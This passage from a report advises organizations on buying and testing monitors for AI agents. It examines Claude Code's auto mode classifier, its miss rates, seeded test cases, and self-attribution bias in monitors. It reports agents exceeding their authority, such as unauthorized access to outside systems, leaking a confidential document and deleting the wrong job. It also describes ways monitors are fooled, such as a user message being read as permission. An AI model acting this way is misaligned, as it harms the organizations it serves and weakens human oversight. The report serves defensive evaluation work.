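Skilled buyers protected themselves. When a typical increase in the cost of a downgrade gave the rating agencies more reason to be lenient, the banks that made the loans charged a margin over the base rate that was about 6% higher. Mutual funds and other investors who bought the loans later, and tended to know less, did not demand the same premium. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. The conflict of interest did the most harm to those least able to recognize it, so a customer has good reason to keep some skill of its own even if it cannot change its provider.

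Having investors pay for credit ratings would not eliminate conflicts of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research suggesting that these ratings can lean toward what the paying investors prefer, although scrutiny from a company's own investors can counteract this. Similarly, if a customer's managers mainly want fewer alarms from an AI monitor, even a completely independent vendor will face pressure to provide fewer.

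### When a close relationship improves the check

A provider's defenders can point to evidence from accounting that independence has a drawback. A company's internal auditors check its records and controls, and its external auditors check the accounts it publishes. Before 2002, a US company could hire one firm for both jobs. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress banned this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on the assumption that an external auditor with more fees at stake would be less willing to challenge its client.

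Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012), in *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that before the ban, companies that outsourced internal audit to their external auditor had a lower risk of publishing misleading or fraudulent figures than companies that kept the work in-house or gave it to another outside firm. This suggests that what auditors learned from the internal work improved their external audits, and that this benefit outweighed any loss of independence.

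The comparison with other outside firms is more relevant to AI oversight because both groups of companies had bought the work from specialists. The companies whose specialists knew them better did better. A provider's monitor may likewise catch things that an outside vendor's would miss.

Companies chose their own arrangements, however, so the auditors may not have caused the difference. Companies with sound accounts might have been more comfortable letting one firm see everything. The study also measured the risk of bad reporting, which is broader than whether auditors disclosed the faults they found.

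The parallel with AI providers is also incomplete. An external auditor that did internal audit was still mostly judging figures its client had produced. A provider that monitors its own model is judging its own product, so it would have to admit its own mistakes and not just a customer's. The provider's knowledge of the model helps most with faults it wants to find. The evidence from Gujarat and the rating agencies is more relevant to faults that would harm the provider if it reported them.

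### Whether reputation is enough

The best argument for trusting large providers is that a provider with thousands of business customers has a lot to lose if a customer proves that the provider hid a fault. There is some evidence for this. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It reported three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic thus published damaging information about its own models, but after a rival's disclosure had made the subject hard to avoid. Outsiders also cannot tell from the published count how many incidents the search missed.

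Reputation also worked in Gujarat's bad audit market, but only for a few firms. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had chosen for themselves. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, though only seven did so by clearly more than chance would explain. A few accurate firms survived alongside very inaccurate ones and seemed to earn more, although the sample was too small to be sure. Having a fairly accurate auditor (75th percentile) rather than a fairly inaccurate one (25th percentile) was associated with 22% fewer costly penalties for the factory.

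The economists think cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they were clean. The signal could work because, according to the regulator's head, the regulator knew which auditors were good. Customers of AI monitors mostly don't know which monitors are good, so a provider can build an excellent reputation on speed and few false alarms alone.

The rating agencies show why reputation may not be enough to keep a provider honest. They had been rating bonds for decades, and investors could eventually see which borrowers defaulted, but the agencies still favored paying clients. Herpfer and Maturana cite two theoretical models in which reputation does not always prevent this. AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House are a similar reason for caution. Burnat and Davidson cite research by Wang and colleagues, which found that many companies kept these commitments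 only partly and that some of the reporting amounted to marketing.

### Questions to ask about a particular provider

A provider's closeness to the model can improve its checks, but its interests can also make them worthless. The internal audit study and the Gujarat experiment illustrate these two extremes. Where a provider falls between them may depend on the fault, so a customer should ask these questions separately for each kind of harm that matters to it.

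| Question | Closer to the internal audit study | Closer to Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| What would the provider lose if this fault became known? | Little, because an outsider caused it or a fix is ready | A lot, because it would cost sales or take months to fix |
| Who picks the tests and sets the thresholds? | The customer can see and change them | The provider does, and can change them without notice |
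| Has the tool exposed serious faults in the provider's own model? | Yes, with dates and numbers | The provider's examples are all user errors and outside attacks |
| Could anyone else discover what the tool missed? | Yes, because customers hold the records and run their own checks | Only the provider has the records |
| Does the tool also work on rival models? | Yes, with the same tests and thresholds | No, so nobody can compare results |
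| What happens inside the provider after a bad result? | Someone outside the sales team can delay a release, and has done so | The team that sells the model decides |
| What could the customer do after a bad result? | Restrict or replace the agent within weeks | Complain and keep paying |

A sales team can give reassuring answers to most of these questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter standard for questions about who controls AI systems, and it suits these questions well. An answer must name the person who made the decision, give a date, and include a number that someone else could measure. If the provider claims that someone can stop a release, it has to show that the person has used or tested that power, or admit that this has never happened. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge especially informative. A provider that reports no such changes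 in two years may have made no mistakes, but it is more likely that nobody could challenge it effectively.

The invented insurer's provider has every reason to catch fraudsters who hide instructions in claim forms, and it sees far more of these attacks than the insurer does. But when the agent wrongly pays a claim without any outside attack, the insurer depends on the provider's score, which it cannot reproduce. The insurer can take an alert about such a payment seriously, because the provider gains little by raising false doubts about its own model. A month without alerts should not reassure the insurer until its own staff have tested whether the monitor catches such payments.

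## Deciding which oversight tools to buy and which work to keep

A provider's monitor can be worth buying despite the conflict of interest, because the realistic alternative is often an employee who approves almost everything. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked developers for permission before most file edits and commands on their computers. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most were probably harmless, but many users evidently did not want to see them. About 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

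A company could build its own monitor instead. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building one, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website. Zhou's prototype sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou shelved it when Anthropic released a similar feature, called auto mode. That was sensible for a side project, since Anthropic sees far more incidents than Nuro and has more people to work on them.

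### How auto mode replaces the human approver

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides whether the agent may take an action. Claude Code first applies the customer's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. It then allows most actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder, which developers can review and undo later. The classifier checks nearly all other actions before they run, including most shell commands.

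According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the classifier works in two stages. It first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again, this time writing out its reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. Both stages together blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the oversteps. Anthropic accepted more missed oversteps in return for far fewer interruptions. A provider could make this choice without telling anyone, but Anthropic published both error rates. An outside test, *Measuring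 the Permission Gate*, found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code goes back to asking the developer only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and customers cannot change these limits. Zhou's prototype would have shown a person every sensitive action. A team that switches from such a design to auto mode gets a better-tested classifier but sees fewer difficult cases.

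### From option to default in 2026

Auto mode began in March as a trial for Team plan customers. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned that the feature did not eliminate risk and recommended using it in isolated environments. In June, Anthropic (2026) let customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud opt in. By July, those customers no longer had to opt in, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while enterprise customers still had to choose it.

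That exception has since ended. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan, including Enterprise, for current versions of Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Organizations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, as do scripts that run the agent unattended. Administrators can choose another starting mode or turn auto mode off for everyone.

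An enterprise that has done nothing may therefore have acquired a provider's monitor through a software update. Anthropic promised to notify enterprise administrators before the change, but someone at the company should still decide whether the monitor suits its work and record the reasons, as for any other purchase of this importance.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment it published in August. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

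The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Tiredness explains only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%.

The testers worked in an artificial setting and not on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's files were at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, which gives a good estimate of how testers perform on average but cannot show whether some people are reliably better than others. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas agents often do harm through actions that would be fine in another context. Anthropic designed and published this study of its own product just as it was making the product the default.

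A high catch rate also can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's earlier figure of 0.4% for false blocks makes it implausible that the classifier was blocking indiscriminately, although that figure came from different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This only weakly supports the experiment's findings, because developers had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

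Anthropic's staff have sometimes been less cautious than its documentation. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as telling him that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". According to the documentation, auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

### How much the human approver added

A company might keep its human approvers and add the classifier, hoping to combine the benefits of both. The experiment gives some idea of how well that would work. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

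| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16. They caught six, or about 5%. The commands that got past the classifier therefore tended to get past people too. Blocking a command whenever either the classifier or a tester flagged it would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

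If each command counts as a separate trial, an overlap this bad would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If a few of them caused most of the classifier's misses, the result is less certain.

A routine human approver therefore added very little in this experiment. The testers were in the middle of other work, faced a stream of similar requests and had no particular reason to expect a dangerous one. A trained reviewer with ten cases to examine, a full log and practice on past misses might add more. Anthropic's figures suggest that people pay more attention to larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They presumably reject some plans just because they wanted something else, but they are still reading them.

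A buyer considering a second monitor should likewise ask what share of the first monitor's misses it would catch. That share may be much lower than the second monitor's overall catch rate. Two monitors built on the same company's models may well miss the same problems, though monitors from different suppliers can too.

### Comparing the four kinds of supplier

The provider is one of the four kinds of supplier. The table shows how they tend to compare, though a particular product may differ.

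| | Model provider | Cloud platform | Independent vendor | In-house, from open-source tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model internals | Full | Little, except for the platform's own models | None for most commercial models | None, unless the organization runs the model itself |
| Independence from the model's maker | Lowest | Varies, because platforms make models or invest in companies that do | High, unless a model provider buys the vendor | Highest, though a provider may maintain the tools |
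| Cost | Low, and sometimes part of the subscription | Fees that rise with use | A separate license, plus work to connect it | No license fee, but the most staff time |
| New exposure of data | Little, since the provider already receives the agent's prompts | Little, if the agents already run there | A new company handles prompts and documents, unless the customer hosts the tool | None, if the monitor's model runs in-house too |
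| Ease of replacement | Hard, if the tool works only with that provider's agents | Easy to change models, harder to change clouds | Easy to change models, but a new owner may change the product | Easy to move, but only while the staff who maintain it stay |

Price and convenience favor the provider. Anthropic has stopped charging for the classifier on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Sacra's *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals*, a short note by an investment research firm, argues that banks, hospitals and governments may choose a provider's evaluation tools because they fit within an existing contract and security review. An independent vendor would need its own approval to receive legal files or health records. The note is an analyst's opinion rather than a study of purchases, but its reasoning is plausible. A buyer can therefore end up with the least independent option because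 it was easier to approve.

A purchased tool can change after the buyer approves it. Anthropic (2026) recorded changes to auto mode's behavior on October 30, October 31 and November 6. Frequent changes can be a good sign, since attackers also change their methods, but a buyer's September comparison may no longer describe the current product.

### What only the provider can see

When a commercial model runs on the provider's servers, only the provider can examine the model's internal activity while it works. The provider also knows before its customers when the model will change, sees other customers' incidents, and in some cases sees the agent's full reasoning. No independent vendor can match this access unless the provider shares it.

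A provider's tool may not make much use of this advantage. Auto mode's classifier works mainly from the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. In an ordinary session, all of the classifier's input passes through the customer's computer, so an independent vendor could build a monitor that uses the same information.

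Privileged access matters more when an agent's actions all look harmless and only its reasoning shows what it is trying to do. Anthropic notes that a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch such a case, while one that sees only actions would miss it. Before paying extra or giving up independence for a provider's inside knowledge, a buyer should therefore ask which of the tool's checks depend on information that nobody else can get.

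### Dividing the work

An organization can buy software to read thousands of agent actions and flag the suspicious ones. People do this badly, as the testers showed, and software does it cheaply. The organization should keep four smaller jobs: defining harm, holding the test cases, judging disputed flags and ordering an agent to stop. These jobs require knowledge of its own work, and without them it cannot tell whether the detection works well.

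*Defining harm.* Auto mode comes with a long list of actions to block, such as deleting large amounts of cloud storage or sending sensitive data to outside addresses. The list is a good starting point, and the provider probably knows more than most customers about new kinds of attack. But the provider cannot know everything that would do harm at a particular company. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages and emails to other people. Sending them is ordinary, but he did not want an agent doing it on his behalf.

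The provider also decides how its classifier interprets permission. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Users can also lift some blocks by telling the agent that a specific action is allowed. A company that wants a limit to hold whatever its developers say can use a deny rule, which forbids the action in every mode.

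*Holding test cases.* If a provider has the customer's test cases, it can tune its monitor to pass them. Anthropic followed this principle when it hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. A customer can buy the software that runs its tests, but it should write at least some of the cases itself and keep them from the company whose monitor it is testing.

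*Judging disputed flags.* Disputes arise when the monitor blocks something that an employee considers legitimate, or passes something that turns out to be harmful. They are few enough for people to examine properly, and staff learn from them how the agent and the monitor fail. If the provider's support team settles them, the provider gains that experience instead of the customer.

*Ordering a stop.* A provider's automatic stop is a useful extra safeguard, but the provider can change how it works. In its article on how it built auto mode, Anthropic wrote that the software would end an unattended run if the classifier blocked too many actions. According to the current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the blocked actions and lets the agent keep working. The change may be reasonable, since false alarms no longer end an overnight run. But a company that had relied on the automatic stop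 would need another one. Its own staff should be able to cut off the agent's access without the provider's software.

Gusto, which sells payroll and other software to small businesses, divides the work roughly this way, according to Vorwerck. Its engineers use auto mode for most tasks, but the company's own software first limits which outside tools the agents can reach. When a task affects the systems that customers rely on, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic also recommends that a person review such changes. Judging by the experiment, hand checking is likely to work only if the engineer does it rarely enough to stay alert.

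### UK nuclear guidance on what to retain

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has developed the idea of the smart buyer in more detail than anyone has for AI. Companies that run nuclear sites hire contractors for much of their work, including safety analysis, but remain responsible for the result. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) tells inspectors how to judge whether a company has kept enough skill to meet that responsibility.

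ONR expects an intelligent customer to know when it needs outside work, specify that work, set the standards for it, supervise it and decide whether to accept it. The company must understand the contractor's analysis well enough to see its limitations and challenge the contractor, though it need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself. It should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety argument to the regulator. Similarly, a company that buys a monitor would have its own staff, rather than the seller's, explain to the board which harms the monitor catches and how the staff know this.

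Under the guidance, the company should also have a written policy on what to make and what to buy. Commercial considerations may influence the policy but not override safety. The company should name the posts responsible for the intelligent customer's work and check that the people in them are competent. It should then look for weak points, such as a task that only one contractor can do, and plan for that contractor's departure. ONR calls the board the "ultimate" intelligent customer and expects its members to be trained for the role.

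ONR gives special treatment to the designer of a new plant, whose position is close to that of an AI provider. At first, the designer knows much more about the plant than the company that will run it. ONR accepts this but always treats the designer as an outside resource, even if the relationship lasts for the life of the plant. It expects the company to plan to take over the knowledge it needs, so that its own capability grows as the designer's role shrinks. An organization that starts with a provider's monitor could set similar goals. In the first quarter, staff might rely on the provider's default rules. By the end of the year, they might have their own list of harms and a set of test cases drawn from incidents at work.

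Inspectors ask for evidence of how the company wrote the specification and judged the bids, why it chose that contractor, and how it decided that the finished work was good enough. A buyer of AI oversight could answer the same questions about its monitor. If the answer to most of them is that the monitor came with the agent, the buyer has not yet acted as an intelligent customer.

The guidance sets out what ONR expects but does not measure whether companies that comply have fewer accidents. ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed to several disasters, including the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, but a list of disasters leaves out the contracts that went well. ONR can also enforce its expectations through the conditions of a nuclear license, whereas most organizations that run AI agents have no inspector checking their skill as buyers. Few agents can do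 as much damage as a reactor, and ONR itself allows companies to adjust oversight to the risk. Smaller buyers of AI need that part of its approach most.

### A small firm, a bank and a public agency

A 12-person web design firm whose developers use a coding agent, for example, should buy the provider's monitor and leave most of the settings alone. Building its own monitor would take weeks the firm doesn't have, and the result would probably be worse. The owner can still write a one-page list of things the agent must never do, enter them as deny rules, and keep a dozen test cases based on past mistakes.

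ONR's *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations*, published in March 2026, accepts that small organizations will outsource more than large ones, that one person may hold two roles, and that only one employee will have certain skills. But it expects these organizations to be good at specifying and judging what they buy, and to plan for that employee's departure. The web design firm needs a second person who knows how to cut off the agent and has done it at least once.

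A small firm should rely on the provider's monitor if it could recover from the worst thing the agent is able to do and if the realistic alternative is approval requests that nobody reads. The firm can often make recovery possible by limiting the agent's access. If the agent works on a copy of a client's website and the firm has a separate backup, a missed error takes an afternoon to fix. If the agent could delete the only copy or send money, the firm should remove that access before it spends anything on a better monitor. If the agent needs that access to be useful, the firm should have a person carry out the dangerous step.

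A bank has more to lose and can afford more checks. It can buy the provider's monitor for most of its agents' work and add a monitor from an independent vendor for payments. It should choose the second monitor by testing candidates on harmful actions the first one missed. The bank's fraud and compliance staff should define harm, because they know which unusual payments are legitimate. A small team should judge disputed flags often enough to stay in practice, and it needs the authority to stop an agent even if the business unit running it objects. The bank should not ask hundreds of employees to approve individual actions and count this as a further safeguard, since the experiment suggests they would catch little that the classifier missed.

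A public agency has a different problem, because a purchased monitor may not flag the harm that matters most. Suppose an agency uses an agent to read applications for disability benefits and draft decisions. A provider's monitor may be very good at detecting hidden instructions in an application or an attempt to send medical records elsewhere. It is unlikely to detect that the agent has misread a rule and drafted a refusal for someone who qualifies, because drafting refusals is part of the job the agency gave the agent.

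The agency can buy protection against attacks and leaks, but its own caseworkers have to define a wrongful refusal, write test applications with known correct answers and examine disputed decisions. Applicants should be able to dispute a decision themselves because they have the strongest reason to find the mistake, as did the postmasters who challenged Horizon's figures. If the agency no longer has caseworkers who could decide an application without the agent, it should hire or train some before it lets the agent draft refusals.

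## Testing the provider's monitor with cases of one's own

A buyer that has divided the work sensibly still doesn't know how many harmful actions its monitor misses, and reading ordinary traffic is rarely enough to find out. At the invented insurer, a reviewer who reads 500 of the 99,000 unflagged tasks each month will find one harmful task every 20 months on average. One find in that time is compatible with anywhere from less than one missed case a month to about 55.

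Sixty seeded cases, which staff plant to test the monitor, contain as many harmful actions as that reviewer would find in about a century. Reading tasks at random still helps staff find kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. Ordinary traffic also works well for counting false alarms, because staff already read every task the monitor flags.

### Drawing cases from real incidents

The best source of cases is the organization's own history of agent actions that staff refused, reversed or learned about from customer complaints. Anthropic collected the 52 real oversteps in its March 2026 test of auto mode this way, from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The insurer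 could turn this into a case where an agent closes the wrong customer's claim because two claim numbers look alike.

Each harmful test case needs a matching harmless one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents every test scenario in four versions that differ in what the agent is allowed to do. The insurer could plant the same $6,400 payment twice, once where the policy database shows that the customer is covered and once where the only evidence of cover is a broker's email. A monitor that reacts only to the size of the payment will treat the two alike.

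Without a harmless twin for each forbidden test case, a monitor that blocks actions indiscriminately can appear to have good judgment. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the monitors that approve or block actions in three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, Claude Code's monitor blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones. Codex's monitor blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones. The researchers could not show that any of the three monitors distinguished between forbidden and permitted actions.

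In another test, a stronger model serving as Claude Code's monitor refused to answer whenever the software asked it to reason about an action. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

### Planting cases without doing harm

A seeded case must look real to the monitor but be unable to cause damage. The safest method is replay, in which staff take the log of a real task, add or change one action, and send the edited log to the monitor without carrying out the action. Yang and colleagues rechecked recorded actions this way.

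If a monitor works only inside a live product, staff can run the agent in a sealed copy of the system, with imitation tools that log commands and affect nothing real. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode this way on 128 tasks, which cost about $16 and took a little over six hours. Writing good cases will probably cost far more than running them.

The wording of a case can spoil the test. In experiments for *Ajar* (2026), researchers wanted an agent to propose harmful actions so that they could record auto mode's decisions. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as permission. They had to move the instruction to the agent's background instructions. Similarly, an insurer that tells its agent to pay a fraudster tests only whether the monitor allows actions the user has ordered.

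If staff plant test cases in live work, someone outside the reviewing team should keep a sealed list of them. Otherwise a conscientious supervisor may report an invented fraud to the police.

### Keeping the cases from the provider

Anthropic reports that when Apollo Research retested auto mode with attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If Apollo had only reused its original attacks, the results could not have shown whether the classifier had improved in general or had only learned to catch those attacks.

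An organization can't keep its test cases completely secret from a provider that hosts the monitor, because every case passes through the provider's servers. It can still mix the cases with ordinary tasks and keep to itself the list of which ones are harmful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) advises treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them. Replacing every case would make it hard to compare one version of a monitor with the next, so a reasonable compromise is to keep half and replace the other half each time. If the monitor improves only on the old half, the provider may have tuned it to those cases, deliberately or not.

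### How many cases are enough

Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is *p* and staff plant *n* unrelated harmful cases. The monitor catches each one with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it catches them all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 5% of harmful actions would catch 59 out of 59 only 4.8% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. If staff plant 59 cases and see no misses, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. For any other target, they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

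*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 cases. For small *p*, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This approximation gives 60 cases for a miss rate of 5% and 300 for 1%.

A monitor that misses a case or two can still meet the target, but staff need a larger set to show it.

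| Misses found | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Staff should choose the number of cases before they start. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

A small set of cases can show that a monitor is bad, but not that it is good. A monitor with the insurer's 20% miss rate would miss at least one of 14 cases about 96% of the time. But if the web design firm runs its dozen cases and sees no misses, it can claim only that the miss rate is below about 22%.

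The formula assumes that the cases are unrelated. Sixty cases made by writing six versions of each of ten incidents contain less information than 60 different incidents. If the monitor's results on versions of the same incident have a correlation of 0.5, the set provides about as much information as 17 unrelated cases (60/(1 + 5 × 0.5)).

The result also applies only to the kinds of harm in the set, in the proportions staff chose. If the insurer splits its 60 cases evenly among four kinds of harm and the monitor catches all 15 of one kind, that supports only the claim that it misses fewer than 18% of such cases. The insurer would do better to use all 60 cases for wrongful payments, which cost it the most, and test the other kinds later.

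### Repeating the test after an update

When staff rerun the cases after a change to the agent's model, the monitor or the monitor's rules, a small change in the score is weak evidence that the update had an effect. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's monitor judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times and counted 13, 10 and 16 misses. A buyer who saw 10 misses before an update and 16 after it might blame the update for ordinary variation.

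Running each case several times on the current version shows how much the results vary before anything changes. Five runs of one case still count as one case in the formula. If the monitor catches a case in only three of five runs, it could miss the real action, which will happen only once.

### Why published miss rates differ so much

Auto mode is one of the few monitors with several published miss rates, and they range from under 6% to 81%.

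| Test | Harmful actions missed | What the cases were |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About 9 of 52 (17%) | Real oversteps by its employees' agents |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) | Artificial attempts to leak data |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 7% | Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 115 of 142 (81%) | Ambiguous requests, counting every forbidden change |
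| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 64 of 91 (70%) | Ambiguous requests, counting only actions the classifier checked |
| Yang and colleagues | 13 of 24 (54%) | The same requests, with newer software |

Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 were oversteps that somebody had noticed. The classifier may do worse on those that nobody noticed, just as the commands it missed in the experiment with 1,053 testers were unusually hard for people too. The 7% also makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because it combines unseen attacks with ones that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

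The 81% comes from AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests written by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. A typical request asked an agent to clean up old jobs in a certain range when some jobs in that range belonged to other people. The agent made or attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something it was not permitted to change. Auto mode allowed 115 of these 142 (81%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%). In 51 of the 115, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, where the classifier does not check edits. An AI judge decided which changes were forbidden, and a person who rechecked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

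The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's 17% is the share of the real oversteps the classifier examined that it let through. The benchmark's 81% is the share of oversteps that the whole permission system let through on tasks designed to be confusing, including actions the classifier never saw. The benchmark's researchers warn against comparing their figure with Anthropic's, and neither figure measures how often ordinary agent actions do harm.

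Yang and colleagues' retest in November suggests another reason for the high miss rates on ambiguous requests. Across the three products, their agents proposed 143 forbidden actions. For 132 of these, the monitor would have had to guess the rule forbidding the action, because that rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

The researchers then added a short statement of what each request covered, such as only the test files belonging to a particular employee and project. Claude Code's monitor missed 16 of its 24 forbidden actions without the statement and 2 with it, and its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. The researchers took these statements from the benchmark's answer key, so employees' instructions will be less complete and will probably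 help less.

A customer can run its own cases through the monitor twice, first with instructions as employees normally write them and then with the relevant rule spelled out. If the misses disappear in the second run, the easiest fix is to write down the rule, but if they remain, the problem is in the monitor.

### When a model goes easy on its own work

The provider's monitor may run on the same model as the agent or a closely related one, so a buyer might worry that the model will judge its own actions too leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the ten models they tested came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

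The researchers kept the action the same and changed only how the model encountered it. In the neutral version, the model saw the action in a new conversation, as something a user had submitted. In the self-review versions, the model rated the action either in the same reply that produced it or in its next turn.

In one experiment, models repaired faulty software and rated the repairs, and automatic tests showed which repairs worked. The researchers measured discrimination, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen working repair above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Discrimination was 0.99 when the model rated its work in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. When rating in the same reply, the monitor put about 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, compared with about one in a new conversation.

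The models mostly became too generous toward their failures. In another experiment, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions when it was reviewing its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Letting a model reason more had no consistent effect.

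Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias arose when the action appeared in the model's own turns in the conversation. Using the same provider, or even the same model, for the agent and the monitor therefore doesn't cause the bias by itself. A provider can largely avoid it by reviewing each action in a fresh conversation. Auto mode's classifier judges actions in a separate step, from a record without the agent's explanations, which should help. A product that asks the agent whether its last action was safe is much more exposed to the bias, so a buyer should find out which design it is getting.

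Seeded cases can hide this bias. In the software repair experiment, discrimination stayed at 0.99 under self-review when another model had written the repairs. An organization that tests a self-reviewing monitor only with cases its staff wrote could conclude that the monitor is nearly perfect. It also needs to test the monitor on harmful actions that the agent itself produces. It can get these by running the agent in a sealed copy of the system on tasks where it has gone wrong before. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the bias could be larger or smaller in an agent that has been working for hours.

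### Mistakes that different companies' models share

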